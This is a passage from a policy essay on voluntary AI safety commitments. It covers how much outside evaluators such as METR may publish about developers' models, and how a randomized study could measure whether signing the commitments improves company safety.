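These laws make some signatures less informative. Once a large American developer has to publish a framework, its promise to publish one no longer shows that the company is careful. Outsiders can learn more from promises that go beyond the law, such as common thresholds or a rule for halting development. Companies may hesitate to make such promises if they expect legislators to write them into law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a national system, and the Accord says its measures may eventually become law.

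### What outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators can see much more than a company publishes, but the company usually controls some of what they may reveal. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

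OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if OpenAI releases a model before the evaluator publishes its concerns about it.

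Redactions undermine a review less if evaluators can show where they relied on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to point out each conclusion that depended on this material, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't check themselves.

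An evaluator's independence also depends on what it could lose by criticising a company. An auditor that a company hires under the Accord will probably want to keep its client. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR could lose that access if it criticised a company.

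Anthropic and OpenAI announced these agreements within two months of signing the Accord, and signing may have sped them up. Either company might also count its evaluators as the outside auditor it promised. But both companies had outside testing before the Accord. METR lists evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude, done in partnership with the companies, from March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also dates the company's support for independent testing to GPT-4. The Accord may still have changed how much access evaluators get.

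### A study that could measure the effect

Governments could measure the effect of the next set of commitments if they planned the study before anyone signed. For example, a government that wants to invite 40 AI companies could have independent testers score all of them, then invite 20 chosen at random in January and the other 20 a year later.

Suppose 15 of the 20 companies invited first sign, and two of the other 20 ask to join early. Over the year, the average score rises by 4 points in the group invited first and by 1 point in the other group. The early invitations therefore raised the average score by about 3 points and the share of signers by 65 percentage points, from 10 to 75 percent. Dividing 3 by 0.65 gives an effect of about 4.6 points for companies that signed because of the invitation.

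This calculation includes the invited companies that refused, because they may have been less careful from the start and leaving them out would bring back the selection problem. It assumes that an invitation has no effect unless the company signs. That would be false if officials used the meeting to warn companies about future laws, so they would have to give invited and uninvited companies the same warnings.

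Forty companies might be too few. If changes in score have a standard deviation of 10 points, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between the groups, but not one of 3 points. If more precise tests reduced the standard deviation to 3 points, the study could barely detect a 3-point difference. Far fewer than 40 developers are at the frontier, so the study would also have to include smaller companies, and its results might not apply to the leading ones.

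The scores should rely on outcomes that companies don't report. Testers could give every company's models the same dangerous requests and count how often the safeguards fail. They could also report the same kinds of flaw to each company and measure how long it takes to fix them. Non-signers couldn't opt out of tests on models that anyone can use. METR has already evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, and neither company signed at Seoul.

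Security inside companies is harder to measure. Incident reports will help only if researchers can link them to particular companies, but California's law provides for anonymised public summaries. An honest company may also report more incidents than a careless one that fails to notice them. Researchers could instead count incidents that victims or other outsiders discovered, though these would be rare.

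It's too late to choose the Accord's signers at random, but researchers could still reconstruct part of a baseline. Many models from before September 2026 are still available, so testers could compare them with later models from the same companies. They could do the same for Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign.

New York's law takes effect the day after the Accord's first deadline, so either could cause an improvement in early 2027. If Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign, also have to comply with the law and improve as much as the signers, the law is the more likely cause; if only the signers improve, the Accord is. But with only two non-signers to compare against, a change at either company for unrelated reasons could reverse the result.
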